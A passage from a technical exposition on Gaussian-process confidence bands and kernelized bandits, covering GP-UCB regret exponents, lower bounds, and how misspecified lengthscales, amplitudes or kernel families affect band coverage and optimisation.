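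Their printed formula needs a correction when the assumed noise variance is below 1. The formula is $B+R\sqrt{\log\det(K_t+\bar\lambda I)+2\log(1/\delta)}$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the larger of 1 and the assumed variance, and it omits the division of $R$ by $\sigma_\eta$. Suppose $R=\sigma_\eta=0.1$, $B=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and the function is zero everywhere. After one measurement, the printed formula gives a multiplier of 1.23, and the band at the measured input misses zero in 22 per cent of repetitions, when it should miss in at most 10 per cent. The version in the table gives a multiplier of 4.0.

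Fiedler and colleagues also give an error bound that uses no determinant, for inputs fixed in advance. Its half-width is $B\sigma_t(x)$ plus a noise term proportional to the size of the weights at $x$. Far from the data the weights vanish, leaving only $B\sigma_t(x)$. Near the data the noise term is crude, because it bounds the noise by the length of the whole noise vector. With 100 readings and $\delta=0.1$, the factor on the weights is 11.6, compared with 2.4 for a bound that holds at only a single input.

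Recent papers have refined the noise term. Flynn and Reeb (2025), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, obtain narrower bands by solving an optimisation problem whose dual remains easy to compute as the data grow. Because the constant $R$ can be much larger than the typical size of the noise, *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales* (2025) gives a bound that also uses the noise variance. Earlier bounds of that type grew with the dimension of the Hilbert space, which is infinite for the usual kernels.

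### The extra factor in the regret

Even with the better constants, the multiplier for a fixed function of bounded norm grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, compared with $\sqrt{\log T}$ for draws from the prior on a finite set. The regret bound is therefore of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ instead of $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, up to logarithms. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the difference is minor because $\gamma_T$ grows only as a power of $\log T$.

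For Matérn kernels it is not. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny showed in 2021 that $\gamma_T$ is of order $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ up to logarithms, which makes the exponent of $T$ in the regret bound

$$\frac12+\frac{d}{2\nu+d}.$$

The exponent of $T$ in this bound is below 1 only if $\nu>d/2$. Regret can't grow faster than $T$, since the regret in each round is at most $2B$ when the amplitude is 1, so an exponent of 1 or more is uninformative. With the default $\nu=5/2$, the bound is therefore useless in five or more dimensions. With the weaker bound on $\gamma_T$ available in 2009, the condition was $\nu>d(d+1)/2$, which $\nu=5/2$ met only in one dimension. Srinivas and colleagues wrote that their results guarantee sublinear regret in any dimension, but for Matérn kernels this holds for draws from the prior and not for the fixed functions covered by Theorem 3.

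One remedy is to tell the algorithm that the noise is larger than it is. Let $\lambda$ be the assumed noise variance and $\gamma_T(\lambda)$ the information gain computed with it. Apart from constants and logarithms, the standard argument gives

$$R_T\lesssim\sqrt{T\gamma_T(\lambda)}\,\Bigl(B\sqrt\lambda+R\sqrt{\gamma_T(\lambda)}\Bigr),\qquad \gamma_T(\lambda)\approx(T/\lambda)^{d/(2\nu+d)}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ lowers the information gain, which improves the regret bound until the term $B\sqrt\lambda$ is as large as the noise term, at $\lambda$ of order $T^{d/(2\nu+2d)}$. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas proved in 2023 that GP-UCB tuned this way has regret of order $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$ up to logarithms, for every $\nu>1/2$. The exponent is below 1 in every dimension, and Wang and Zhang (2026) know of no better upper bound for GP-UCB (*On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective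 Optimism*). For $\nu=5/2$, two dimensions and a million rounds, this tuning raises the assumed noise variance by a factor of about 22. The posterior then no longer describes anyone's beliefs about $f$, and its band serves only to choose inputs.

Other algorithms avoid the extra factor by fixing inputs in advance, one batch at a time. For a fixed kernel, the posterior variance does not depend on the observed values, so an algorithm can plan a whole batch by repeatedly picking the input with the largest variance, before it sees any readings from that batch. It then computes the narrow band from those readings alone and discards every input where the band's upper edge lies below the highest lower edge. The next batch starts with a fresh posterior on the remaining inputs. Such methods reach regret of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithms. SupKernelUCB (Valko and colleagues, 2013) was the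 first algorithm to reach that rate, but Vakili and colleagues call it less practical than GP-UCB.

### Is a wide band unavoidable?

At the 2021 Conference on Learning Theory, Vakili and colleagues asked, as an open problem, how slowly the multiplier can grow when the inputs depend on earlier readings, and whether the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ can be removed. They expected that a term of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$ could replace it, up to logarithmic factors. GP-UCB would then have regret of order $\sqrt{dT\gamma_T}$ without any change to the algorithm.

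The answer is no, at least for a bound that is to hold for every kernel. Lattimore had shown in 2023 that the factor is necessary in a version of the problem with continuous time, and the original discrete version remained open until November 2026. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, then constructed a kernel and a way of choosing inputs for which the multiplier must be at least a constant times

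$$B+\frac{R}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{\gamma_T}.$$

The self-normalised bound matches this up to a constant, so for that kernel nobody can improve it except in the constant.

In the construction, an input is a pair $(a,b)$, and the kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in $a$ and a periodic kernel in $b$. The true function is the linear function $-Ba$. The values of $b$ follow a fixed schedule that passes 20 times over the same grid. In each round, $a$ is a weighted sum of the earlier noise terms, cut off at $\pm1$. A sampler that knows the function can compute those terms by subtracting the true values from the readings. The weights make the noise build up in the estimated slope instead of averaging out. With probability at least $6/11$, the error at the point $(1,0)$ exceeds the posterior standard deviation by a factor of the order above.

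No optimiser would choose its inputs like this. The result rules out the conjectured general-purpose narrow band, but it leaves open whether GP-UCB's own choices ever cause the same failure. Hu and Simchi-Levi also note that the question is still open for a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel on its own, since their construction depends on the added linear part.

### Narrow peaks and the best possible rate

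How well could any algorithm do? Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher answered this for the two common kernel families in 2017. For the Matérn kernel in $d$ dimensions, every algorithm has expected regret of order at least

$$T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$$

for some function of norm at most $B$. The hard functions are flat except for one narrow peak at an unknown place.

A peak of width $h$ and height $\Delta$ has an RKHS norm proportional to $\Delta h^{-\nu}$, so a fixed $B$ allows a height of order $h^\nu$. The domain has room for about $h^{-d}$ such peaks. Detecting a peak of height $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ noisy readings at its location, and readings elsewhere give no information about it. Searching the whole domain therefore takes about $h^{-d}/\Delta^2=h^{-(2\nu+d)}$ readings. If the width is $h=T^{-1/(2\nu+d)}$, the search takes all $T$ rounds. The algorithm then spends a constant fraction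 of its rounds away from the peak and incurs regret $\Delta$ in each, for a total of order $T\Delta=T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$.

With $\nu=5/2$, two dimensions, unit noise, a million rounds and all constants set to 1, the peak is 0.14 wide and 0.0072 high. It can be in any of about 52 places, and checking each one takes about 19,000 readings.

Elimination algorithms match this rate up to a logarithmic factor. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) gives this factor as $(\log T)^{\nu/(2\nu+d)}$, omitting logarithms whose power does not depend on $d$. For the squared-exponential kernel, the 2017 lower bound is $\sqrt{T(\log T)^{d/2}}$.

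Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, prove that the worst-case expected regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T/\log T}$ for every continuous, non-constant kernel on a closed and bounded domain. They first compute an optimal allocation of readings to inputs, and from it the effective dimension $d_T$, roughly the number of independent directions in function space that $T$ readings can resolve. For each input in that allocation, they then build a function that peaks there with height $\tfrac14\sigma_\eta\sqrt{d_T/T}$, without using explicit bumps. At any single input, the mean of these functions' squared values is at most $\sigma_\eta^2/(16T)$. On average over the location of the peak, $T$ readings can therefore barely distinguish the function from zero, and the algorithm chooses inputs much as it would if the function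 were zero. For the squared-exponential kernel this raises the lower bound to order $\sqrt{T(\log T/\log\log T)^d}$. For Matérn kernels with $\nu<2$, they show that $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ is the exact order, with no extra logarithmic factors.

GP-UCB itself may be unable to reach the best rate. Wang and Zhang run it on the same kind of problem, one real peak of height $\Delta$ and many empty places that could hide another. With assumed noise variance $\lambda$, GP-UCB keeps returning to an empty place until the upper edge of the band there falls below $\Delta$, which takes about $L_T/\Delta^2$ readings, where $L_T=\lambda\beta_T^2$. About $1/\Delta^2$ would have been enough to rule the place out. The resulting lower bound on its regret for Matérn kernels is of order

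$$T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}\,L_T^{\nu/(2\nu+d)}.$$

With the tuning of Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, $L_T$ is of order $T^{d/(2\nu+2d)}$ up to logarithms. Substituting this into the lower bound gives the exponent $(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)$, which matches their upper bound for every $\nu$ and $d$, so better analysis cannot improve the rate of GP-UCB with that tuning. The lower bound assumes that, with at least constant probability, the band contains $f$ with some margin. It therefore does not apply to the smaller multipliers that practitioners prefer, for which no coverage guarantee is available either.

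The exponents for $\nu=5/2$ in two dimensions, leaving out logarithms, are as follows.

| Setting and algorithm | Exponent of $T$ |
|---|---|
| Bounded norm: Theorem 3 with the 2009 bound on $\gamma_T$ | 1.05 |
| Bounded norm: GP-UCB with the sharper bound on $\gamma_T$ | 0.79 |
| Bounded norm: GP-UCB with raised noise variance | 0.72 |
| Bounded norm: elimination algorithms, and the lower bound for all algorithms | 0.64 |
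| Draw from the prior: GP-UCB | 0.50 |

### Why smoother functions have a worse rate

The last two rows seem reversed. In two dimensions with $\nu=5/2$, functions in the RKHS have smoothness of at least 3.5, while draws from the prior have smoothness just below 2.5. The best possible regret grows faster for the RKHS functions, even though smoother functions should be easier to optimise.

Part of the explanation is that the RKHS norm adds up roughness over the whole domain. A bump of width $h$ and height $h^\nu$ has the same norm for every $h$. A draw has roughly $h^{-d}$ irregularities of about that size, spread everywhere in the domain, so their contribution to its squared norm is of order $h^{-d}$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. A function of bounded norm can have only a few such bumps, but one of them can be in the worst possible place, so the function can be as rough as a draw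 at a single location.

The rest is the difference between an average and a worst case. A draw with amplitude 1 varies by about 1 over a lengthscale, so a moderate number of readings rules out most of the domain, and the small irregularities matter only near the top of the highest peak. For $\nu>2$ that peak is typically quadratic, which is why the regret for draws grows like $\sqrt T$. The hard function for a million rounds is flat except for a peak 0.0072 high. A draw that flat is so improbable that it hardly affects a guarantee that averages over the prior, but the bounded-norm guarantee has to hold for this function too.

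The hard function also changes with $T$. A longer search would find the old peak, so the proof of the lower bound has to use a narrower and lower one. The exponent 0.64 therefore describes the worst function at each horizon, and regret on any one function need not keep growing at that rate.

| | Draw from the prior | Fixed function of bounded norm |
|---|---|---|
| What the probability $1-\delta$ covers | function and noise | noise only |
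| Noise | independent Gaussian, known variance | sub-Gaussian given the past, known $R$ |
| Required knowledge of $f$ | the prior that generated it | the kernel and a bound $B$ |
| Growth of the multiplier | $\sqrt{\log T}$ | $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ |
| Best exponent for $\nu=5/2$, $d=2$ | 0.50 | 0.64 |

On a finite grid, both theorems can apply to the same function, so their multipliers can be compared directly. On the earlier grid of 1,000 inputs, a norm bound of $B=34$ covers more than 99.9 per cent of draws from the prior. The information gain after 1,000 rounds is at least 5.76 nats for any choice of inputs, so the self-normalised multiplier with $\delta=0.1$ is at least 38. The multiplier in Theorem 1 is 6.86 on the same grid. A user who believes in the prior would therefore need a band more than five times as wide to get a guarantee that holds for each fixed function within the norm bound,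 rather than on average over the prior.

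## Bands computed with the wrong lengthscale, amplitude or kernel family

The self-normalised band of the previous section is valid if $f$ has norm at most $B$ under the kernel used to compute the band. Suppose a user knows that $\|f\|_{k_0}\le B$ for one kernel $k_0$ but computes the band with another kernel $k$. Proposition 3 of Fiedler and colleagues shows that the theorem holds unchanged if the RKHS of $k$ contains the RKHS of $k_0$ and no function in the latter has a larger norm under $k$ than under $k_0$. In that case $\|f\|_k\le\|f\|_{k_0}\le B$, which is all the theorem requires of $f$. By the same argument, if norms can grow by at most a factor $c$, the band is valid with $cB$ in place of $B$. If $k_0$'s space has functions that $k$'s space lacks, no value of $B$ covers them.

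### When one RKHS contains another

*On the Inclusion Relation of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Zhang and Zhao, 2011) starts from a criterion that goes back to Aronszajn. The RKHS of $k$ contains the RKHS of $k_0$ exactly when $c^2k-k_0$ is a valid kernel for some constant $c \ge 0$. The smallest such $c$ is the largest factor by which a function's norm can grow when it is measured in the RKHS of $k$ instead of that of $k_0$.

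For stationary kernels this becomes a comparison of two curves. Such a kernel has a spectral density $s(\xi)$, which describes how the prior variance is spread over frequencies $\xi$. Zhang and Zhao show that, when $s$ is positive everywhere,

$$c^2=\sup_{\xi}\frac{s_0(\xi)}{s(\xi)},$$

and that the inclusion fails if this ratio is unbounded. The kernel $k$ can therefore be quite wrong about the share of each frequency, provided that it never understates a share by an unlimited factor. For the usual kernels, the risk is at high frequencies, where both densities tend to zero and one may do so much faster than the other.

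Let $a$ be the lengthscale of $k_0$ and $b$ the lengthscale of $k$, with equal amplitudes. For two Matérn kernels with the same $\nu$, the ratio changes monotonically from $(a/b)^d$ at frequency zero to $(b/a)^{2\nu}$ in the high-frequency limit. Both limits are finite and positive, so the two spaces contain the same functions. A wrong lengthscale therefore increases the norm by at most a constant factor, which is $(a/b)^{d/2}$ if the assumed lengthscale is too short and $(b/a)^\nu$ if it is too long.

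For the squared-exponential kernel, the ratio is

$$\Bigl(\frac ab\Bigr)^d\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12(a^2-b^2)|\xi|^2\Bigr).$$

If $b$ is shorter than $a$, the ratio is largest at frequency zero and the factor is again $(a/b)^{d/2}$, but if $b$ is longer, the ratio grows without limit with frequency. The spaces are therefore nested, as Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) note in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, and each increase in the lengthscale removes functions from the space. The table gives the factor $c$ in one dimension for lengthscales of 0.2 and 0.5.

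| Kernel | True 0.5, assumed 0.2 | True 0.2, assumed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, $\nu=1/2$ | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Matérn, $\nu=3/2$ | 1.58 | 3.95 |
| Matérn, $\nu=5/2$ | 1.58 | 9.88 |
| Squared-exponential | 1.58 | infinite |

The last column grows with $\nu$, and the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel as $\nu \to \infty$. Someone who uses a Matérn-5/2 kernel and overestimates the lengthscale by a factor of 2.5 can still get a valid band, but only with a norm bound almost ten times as large.

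Many users fit a separate lengthscale for each input coordinate. A lemma in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2016) shows that for the squared-exponential kernel the factors then multiply, with one factor of $\sqrt{a_j/b_j}$ per coordinate. If even one coordinate's lengthscale is too long, the inclusion fails, however short the others are.

The same comparison applies to a wrong kernel family. Matérn densities fall like $|\xi|^{-(2\nu+d)}$, so a Matérn space contains those of all smoother Matérn kernels and none of the rougher ones. Every Matérn space also contains every squared-exponential space, but no squared-exponential space contains a Matérn space. Using a rougher family can require only a slightly larger $B$. In one dimension with equal lengthscales, for example, a function's norm under the Matérn-5/2 kernel is at most 1.05 times its squared-exponential norm. However, the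 rougher kernel has a larger information gain, which makes the regret bound larger.

### One bump in two spaces

Take the curve $f(x)=\exp(-x^2/2a^2)$ in one dimension. It is the squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale $a$ centred at zero, so its norm in its own space is exactly 1. Its Fourier transform is $a\,e^{-a^2\omega^2/2}$. Inserting this into the norm for lengthscale $b$ gives a Gaussian integral:

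$$\|f\|_b^2=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,b}\int a^2e^{-a^2\omega^2}e^{b^2\omega^2/2}\,d\omega=\frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2r^2-1}},\qquad r=\frac ab.$$

The integral converges only if $a^2>b^2/2$, so the norm is infinite when $r=a/b\le1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. For $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, $r=2.5$ and the norm is 1.36. If the two lengthscales are swapped, $r=0.4$ and the bump is outside the space.

The bump remains outside the squared-exponential RKHS even when we restrict the problem to a bounded interval. Functions in this RKHS are analytic, so their values on any interval determine them everywhere. A function in the space that matched the bump on $[-1,1]$ would therefore equal it everywhere, which is impossible because the bump is not in the space.

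An infinite norm shows up quickly in the band. Let the true function be the bump with $a=0.2$ and let the band assume lengthscale 0.5. Two exact readings at $x=\pm0.5$ give a prediction of 0.047 at the peak, where the truth is 1, and a posterior standard deviation of 0.593. The error is 1.6 standard deviations. Two more readings at $\pm0.25$ improve the prediction to 0.652, but they cut the standard deviation to 0.049, so the error is now 7.1 standard deviations. A user with $B=1$, which is correct for the true kernel, is a little overconfident with two readings and badly wrong with four. (A later section takes up what happens as the data keep accumulating.)

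### Is a shorter lengthscale always safe?

Fiedler and colleagues conclude from their inclusion rule that underestimating a squared-exponential lengthscale is harmless, but their Proposition 4 omits a norm factor. The proposition says that if $f$ has norm at most $B$ for lengthscale $a$ and the regression uses some $b\le a$, the original theorem holds without change. The inclusion holds, but the rule also requires that norms do not grow, and the bump's norm grows from 1 to 1.36. The proof cites Proposition 4.46 of Steinwart and Christmann's textbook *Support Vector Machines* (2008), which includes the missing factor, $(a/b)^{d/2}$. *Approximation beats concentration?* (2018) derives the same factor from Fourier transforms in a few lines.

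A gap in a proof need not make the statement false, but here the statement does fail in higher dimensions. Take six dimensions, $a=0.5$, $b=0.2$ and the six-dimensional bump, whose norm in its own space is still 1. Put twelve exact readings around the peak, at distance 0.2 in both directions along each axis. Each reading returns 0.923. The kernel with lengthscale 0.2 treats the twelve values as partly separate pieces of evidence that the function is high, and it overshoots:

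$$\mu(0)=1.396,\qquad\sigma(0)=0.288,\qquad f(0)=1.$$

Without noise, the theorem's multiplier is $B=1$, so the band at the peak runs from 1.11 to 1.68 and misses the true value. The theorem formally requires a positive assumed noise variance, but the band still misses when that variance is 0.01.

In one dimension the same arrangement has only two readings. The error is 0.014 and the standard deviation is 0.593, so the missing factor does not matter.

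Restoring the factor makes the guarantee correct but widens the band by an amount that depends heavily on the dimension. For $a/b=2.5$, $B$ must grow by a factor of up to 1.58 in one dimension, 15.6 in six and 98 in ten. The bump needs a bound of 6.26 in six dimensions. With amplitude 1 and a multiplier of 15.6, the band is wider than the whole possible range of a function with norm 1 unless $\sigma$ is below 0.064. A short lengthscale is a safe choice in low dimensions, but in high dimensions the corrected band may be too wide to use.

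### A wrong amplitude

An error in the amplitude is the easiest to correct. Without noise, it is equivalent to a change of units, as in the earlier example of an amplitude 10 per cent too low. Multiplying the kernel by $s^2$ multiplies the posterior standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ by $s$ and divides the norm $\|f\|_k$ by $s$, so the half-width $\|f\|_k\,\sigma(x)$ of the noise-free confidence band does not depend on the amplitude.

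The credible band has no such compensation, because its multiplier is fixed at 1.96. In the earlier example with lengthscale 3, an exact reading $f(0)=1$ and a true value $f(1)=0$, the prediction at $x=1$ is wrong by 0.946.

| Assumed amplitude | $\sigma(1)$ | Smallest norm of $f$ | Confidence half-width | Credible half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.162 | 6.17 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 3.08 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
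| 2 | 0.649 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.27 |

The credible band contains the true value only in the last row, while the confidence band contains it in all three if the user adjusts $B$ whenever the amplitude changes. If the user keeps $B=3.08$ and lowers the amplitude to 0.5, the confidence band's half-width is 0.50 and it also misses the true value. In practice, a fitting routine often sets the amplitude while $B$ stays at some round number, so $B$ doesn't compensate for the change in amplitude.

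With noisy readings, the cancellation is no longer exact. Doubling the amplitude has the same effect on the posterior mean as dividing the assumed noise variance by four. The self-normalised band is valid for any assumed noise variance, so it still holds with the restated $B$, but its noise term and width change.

### What the simulations found

To test their bands, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions of norm 2 on the interval $[-1,1]$. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 random inputs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and assumed a noise variance of 0.5 in the regression. They counted a data set as a failure if the band missed the function at any of 1,000 grid points.

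In the "benign" case of Proposition 4, where the functions came from the space with lengthscale 0.5 and the regression used 0.2, the band contained the function in every repetition. This does not show that the proposition is correct, because the missing factor is at most 1.58 in this one-dimensional experiment, and the multipliers of 4.20 to 4.88 make the band considerably wider than any single function needs.

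The reverse case, with true lengthscale 0.2 and assumed lengthscale 0.5, went as follows.

| $\delta$ | Mean multiplier, assumed 0.2 | Mean multiplier, assumed 0.5 | Functions (of 50) that failed too often, assumed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.45 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.88 | 4.64 | 13 |

"Too often" means in more than $\delta\times10{,}000$ data sets, which is 1,000 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. The count rises as $\delta$ shrinks because the multiplier grows only slightly. From top to bottom, the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000, but the band becomes only 20 per cent wider.

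The longer lengthscale reduces both the multiplier and the posterior standard deviation, which narrows the band. The multiplier is smaller because the kernel matrix has a smaller determinant. With 50 evenly spaced readings, the standard deviation in the middle of the interval would be about 0.19 for lengthscale 0.5 and 0.28 for lengthscale 0.2. At $\delta=0.1$ the half-widths are about 0.7 and 1.2, respectively. A user who cautiously assumes 0.2 when the true lengthscale is 0.5 gets a band about 1.6 times as wide as necessary, before any correction to $B$.

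These multipliers come from the printed formula, which needs the correction described in the previous section. The corrected multiplier for an assumed lengthscale of 0.5 and $\delta=0.1$ is at least 4.66, larger than the one Fiedler and colleagues used even at $\delta=0.0001$, so some of the failures in the table would probably disappear. But the printed formula produced no failures when the assumed lengthscale was too short, so the difference between the two cases does come from the lengthscale.

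### The test functions matter as much as the kernel

All of the failures came from one of the two methods Fiedler and colleagues used to generate functions. That method gives random Gaussian coefficients to the first 50 functions of an orthonormal basis of the RKHS. The other, more usual method picks between 5 and 200 random centres and adds up kernel curves at those centres with random Gaussian weights. Both methods then rescale the result to norm 2. With the usual method, the band with too long a lengthscale never failed more often than it should.

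The reason is probably that the two methods distribute the norm differently. A sum of kernel curves with independent random weights has most of its norm in the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which are the smoothest, while an orthonormal basis with equal random coefficients spreads the norm evenly. Fiedler and colleagues observed that the functions from the basis make sharper turns, which a long lengthscale rules out, although both sets have the same norm under the same kernel.

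The choice of generator also affects how conservative a valid bound looks. Fiedler and colleagues repeated the correctly specified experiment at $\delta=0.01$ with multipliers reduced to as low as 2. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$, a multiplier of 2 still produced no failures. For the squared-exponential kernel with a multiplier near 2, the bound failed on the worst function far more than 1 per cent of the time, especially with functions from the basis. The bound covers every function of norm at most $B$, but a simulation tests only those that its generator tends to produce. This also applies to the favourable result above. A random generator would be unlikely to produce the twelve-reading example, which depends on one particular bump and one particular design.

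### A band that tolerates a kernel error

Theorem 5 of Fiedler and colleagues dispenses with inclusion. It assumes only that the true kernel $k_0$ and the assumed kernel $k$ never differ by more than some known $\epsilon_k$, and that $\|f\|_{k_0}\le B$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all inputs and all $t$,

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\tilde\beta_t\sqrt{\sigma_t^2(x)+S_t^2(x)}+C_t(x)\,\|\mathbf y_t\|.$$

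The proof compares both $f$ and the computed posterior mean with the posterior mean that the true kernel would have given. The original theorem bounds the distance from $f$ to the true-kernel mean, and the term $C_t(x)\|\mathbf y_t\|$ bounds the distance from that mean to the computed one. Because $k_0$ is unknown, the proof replaces each quantity that involves it with an upper bound in terms of $k$ and $\epsilon_k$. These replacements produce $S_t$ and the adjusted multiplier $\tilde\beta_t$, in which the assumed noise variance rises by $t\epsilon_k$. Unlike the ordinary band, this one widens when the observed values are large, because of the $\|\mathbf y_t\|$ term.

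In the experiment with the overlong lengthscale, the new robust band never failed, for any function or any $\delta$, because it was so wide that it excluded nothing. Its average width was 95 at $\delta=0.1$ and 97 at $\delta=0.0001$. Fiedler and colleagues say that this "indicates some conservatism", but that understates the problem, since the bound $B=2$ alone gives a band of width 4 before any measurements.

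The two kernels in this experiment are far apart, with a largest gap of 0.59 at a distance of 0.42, so one might hope for a better result with a smaller error. The formula does not allow much. If $\epsilon_k=0$, so that the kernel is exactly right, the offset is still

$$C_t(x)=\Bigl(\frac1{\sigma_\eta^2}+\bigl\|(K_t+\sigma_\eta^2I)^{-1}\bigr\|\Bigr)\|\mathbf k_t(x)\|.$$

The offset remains even with a perfect kernel because the proof bounds the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their norms, which stays large when the matrices are equal. In the experiment's setting, with a true function of zero and a perfect kernel, the offset is about 66 in the middle of the interval. It also grows with the number of readings, since $\|\mathbf y_t\|$ and $\|\mathbf k_t(x)\|$ each grow roughly like $\sqrt t$.

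A standard identity for the difference of two inverses gives the alternative bound $t\epsilon_k/\sigma_\eta^4$, which, unlike the present bound, vanishes with $\epsilon_k$. With 50 readings and an assumed noise variance of 0.5, the alternative is smaller only if $\epsilon_k$ is below 0.02. A sharper proof would therefore help with tiny kernel errors, but not with a lengthscale wrong by a factor of 2.5.

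### Covering a range of lengthscales

A user who can bracket the lengthscale has a better option, at least when the function is a draw from the prior. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, suppose that each true lengthscale lies between a lower value $\ell'_j$ and an upper value $\ell''_j$. They show that the posterior standard deviation for any lengthscales in that range is at most

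$$\gamma\,\sigma_{\ell'}(x),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\prod_{j=1}^d\frac{\ell''_j}{\ell'_j}},$$

where $\sigma_{\ell'}$ is computed with the shortest lengthscales. This is the factor $(a/b)^{d/2}$ again, and for the same reason. The short-lengthscale kernel times $\gamma^2$ exceeds every other kernel in the range by a valid kernel, and adding a valid kernel to a prior can only increase its posterior variance.

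The band must also allow for the wrong centre, since the posterior mean uses some working lengthscale from the range. Capone and colleagues therefore use the multiplier

$$\gamma\Bigl(\max_\ell\beta(\ell)+\frac{2\|\mathbf y\|}{\sigma_\eta}\Bigr).$$

With 50 readings of a function that is zero everywhere, $\|\mathbf y\|/\sigma_\eta$ is about 7. For a lengthscale range from 0.2 to 0.5 in one dimension and $\beta=4$, the multiplier is about 29, and half of the original 4 is small by comparison. Most of the 29 is the allowance for differences in the band's centre. Capone and colleagues suggest replacing this allowance with the computed difference between the posterior means in the range, which can be much smaller. They also note that $\gamma$ itself can often be smaller, for instance with the squared-exponential kernel.

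The range of lengthscales can come from a posterior distribution over them, which also requires a prior over them. Capone and colleagues see no equally direct way to obtain such a range for a fixed function of bounded norm, so the approach depends on the assumption that $f$ is a draw from the Gaussian-process prior.

### Optimising with the wrong kernel

For an optimiser, the dangerous error is an upper bound that falls below the true maximum in a region the optimiser has not visited. An overlong lengthscale makes this likely, because it lets low readings pull down the band too far away. In a simulation by Neiswanger and Ramdas, described in a later section, a GP-UCB-type algorithm with a misspecified prior kept returning to the wrong point.

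Schulz, Speekenbrink and colleagues studied this problem in *Quantifying mismatch in Bayesian optimization*, a 2016 BayesOpt workshop paper. *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021) cites their work as support for the claim that priors are easy to misspecify, which often leads to poor performance.

*Minimum Regret Search for Single- and Multi-Task Optimization* (2016) tests a mismatch in the harmful direction. Its test functions were draws from a rational quadratic kernel, an average of squared-exponential kernels over many lengthscales, while the optimiser assumed a single squared-exponential kernel with the same nominal lengthscale of 0.1. The rational quadratic kernel's spectral density falls more slowly at high frequencies, so the assumed kernel's function space does not contain that of the rational quadratic kernel. With a matching kernel, minimum regret search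 (which chooses evaluations to reduce the expected regret of its final recommendation) and entropy search (which chooses them to locate the optimum) had performed about equally well. With the mismatch, entropy search was slightly ahead at first but fell behind after about 60 evaluations. A variant of minimum regret search also became considerably worse than the full method. The paper's explanation is that local exploration is riskier under mismatch, since the model more often underestimates the function where it has no data. The paper does not determine how much of the change comes from the mismatch and how much from the shape of the test functions.

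A mismatched prior does not always do severe damage. *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization* (2011) tested several optimisers on functions from outside their assumed prior, and they still found good regions of the domain. It also notes that any algorithm can perform arbitrarily badly if the mismatch is large enough. The bump example shows how this can happen with no sign of trouble in the band, which was narrowest where the error, in standard deviations, was largest.

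The asymmetry between short and long lengthscales suggests starting with a plausible lengthscale and shortening it as the run goes on. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause do this in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) so that the assumed function space eventually contains the objective. Choosing how fast to shorten the lengthscale is part of estimating the kernel during optimisation.

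## Coverage as data accumulate when the assumed smoothness is wrong

In the bump example, two extra readings raised the error at the peak from 1.6 to 7.1 posterior standard deviations. Further readings may not reverse this, because the unknown is a function. The error can grow without limit relative to the posterior standard deviation as data accumulate, whereas enough data usually overcome the prior when the unknown is a fixed, finite list of numbers.

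### How a finite-dimensional prior washes out

Suppose the unknown is a single number $\theta$ with a zero-mean Gaussian prior of variance $v$, measured $n$ times with unit-variance noise. The posterior mean falls short of $\theta$ by $\theta/(1+nv)$ on average, and the posterior standard deviation is $\sqrt{v/(1+nv)}$. If $v=0.01$ and the true value is 1, ten prior standard deviations from zero, the bias is 7.1 posterior standard deviations after 100 readings, 1.0 after 10,000 and 0.1 after a million. The prior's influence vanishes because the bias shrinks like $1/n$, while the standard deviation shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

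The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this to smooth models with finitely many parameters. The posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate, with the variance that estimate has over repeated experiments. Credible sets and confidence sets therefore agree in the limit. *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (Freedman, 1999) gives examples where this agreement fails even in the simplest infinite-dimensional models.

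### The coefficient model

The standard model for studying the failure expands $f$ in a fixed basis with coefficients $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$ and supplies one noisy reading of each:

$$Y_i=\theta_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}Z_i,\qquad Z_i\ \text{independent and standard normal}.$$

This idealises $n$ evenly spaced readings with unit noise. The prior makes the coefficients independent, with mean zero and variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$, and $\alpha$ is then the approximate smoothness of its draws. In one dimension a Matérn kernel has eigenvalues that decay at this rate, with $\alpha=\nu$. The posterior treats each coefficient separately, with

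$$\text{mean}\ \ \frac{n}{i^{1+2\alpha}+n}\,Y_i,\qquad \text{variance}\ \ \frac{1}{i^{1+2\alpha}+n}.$$

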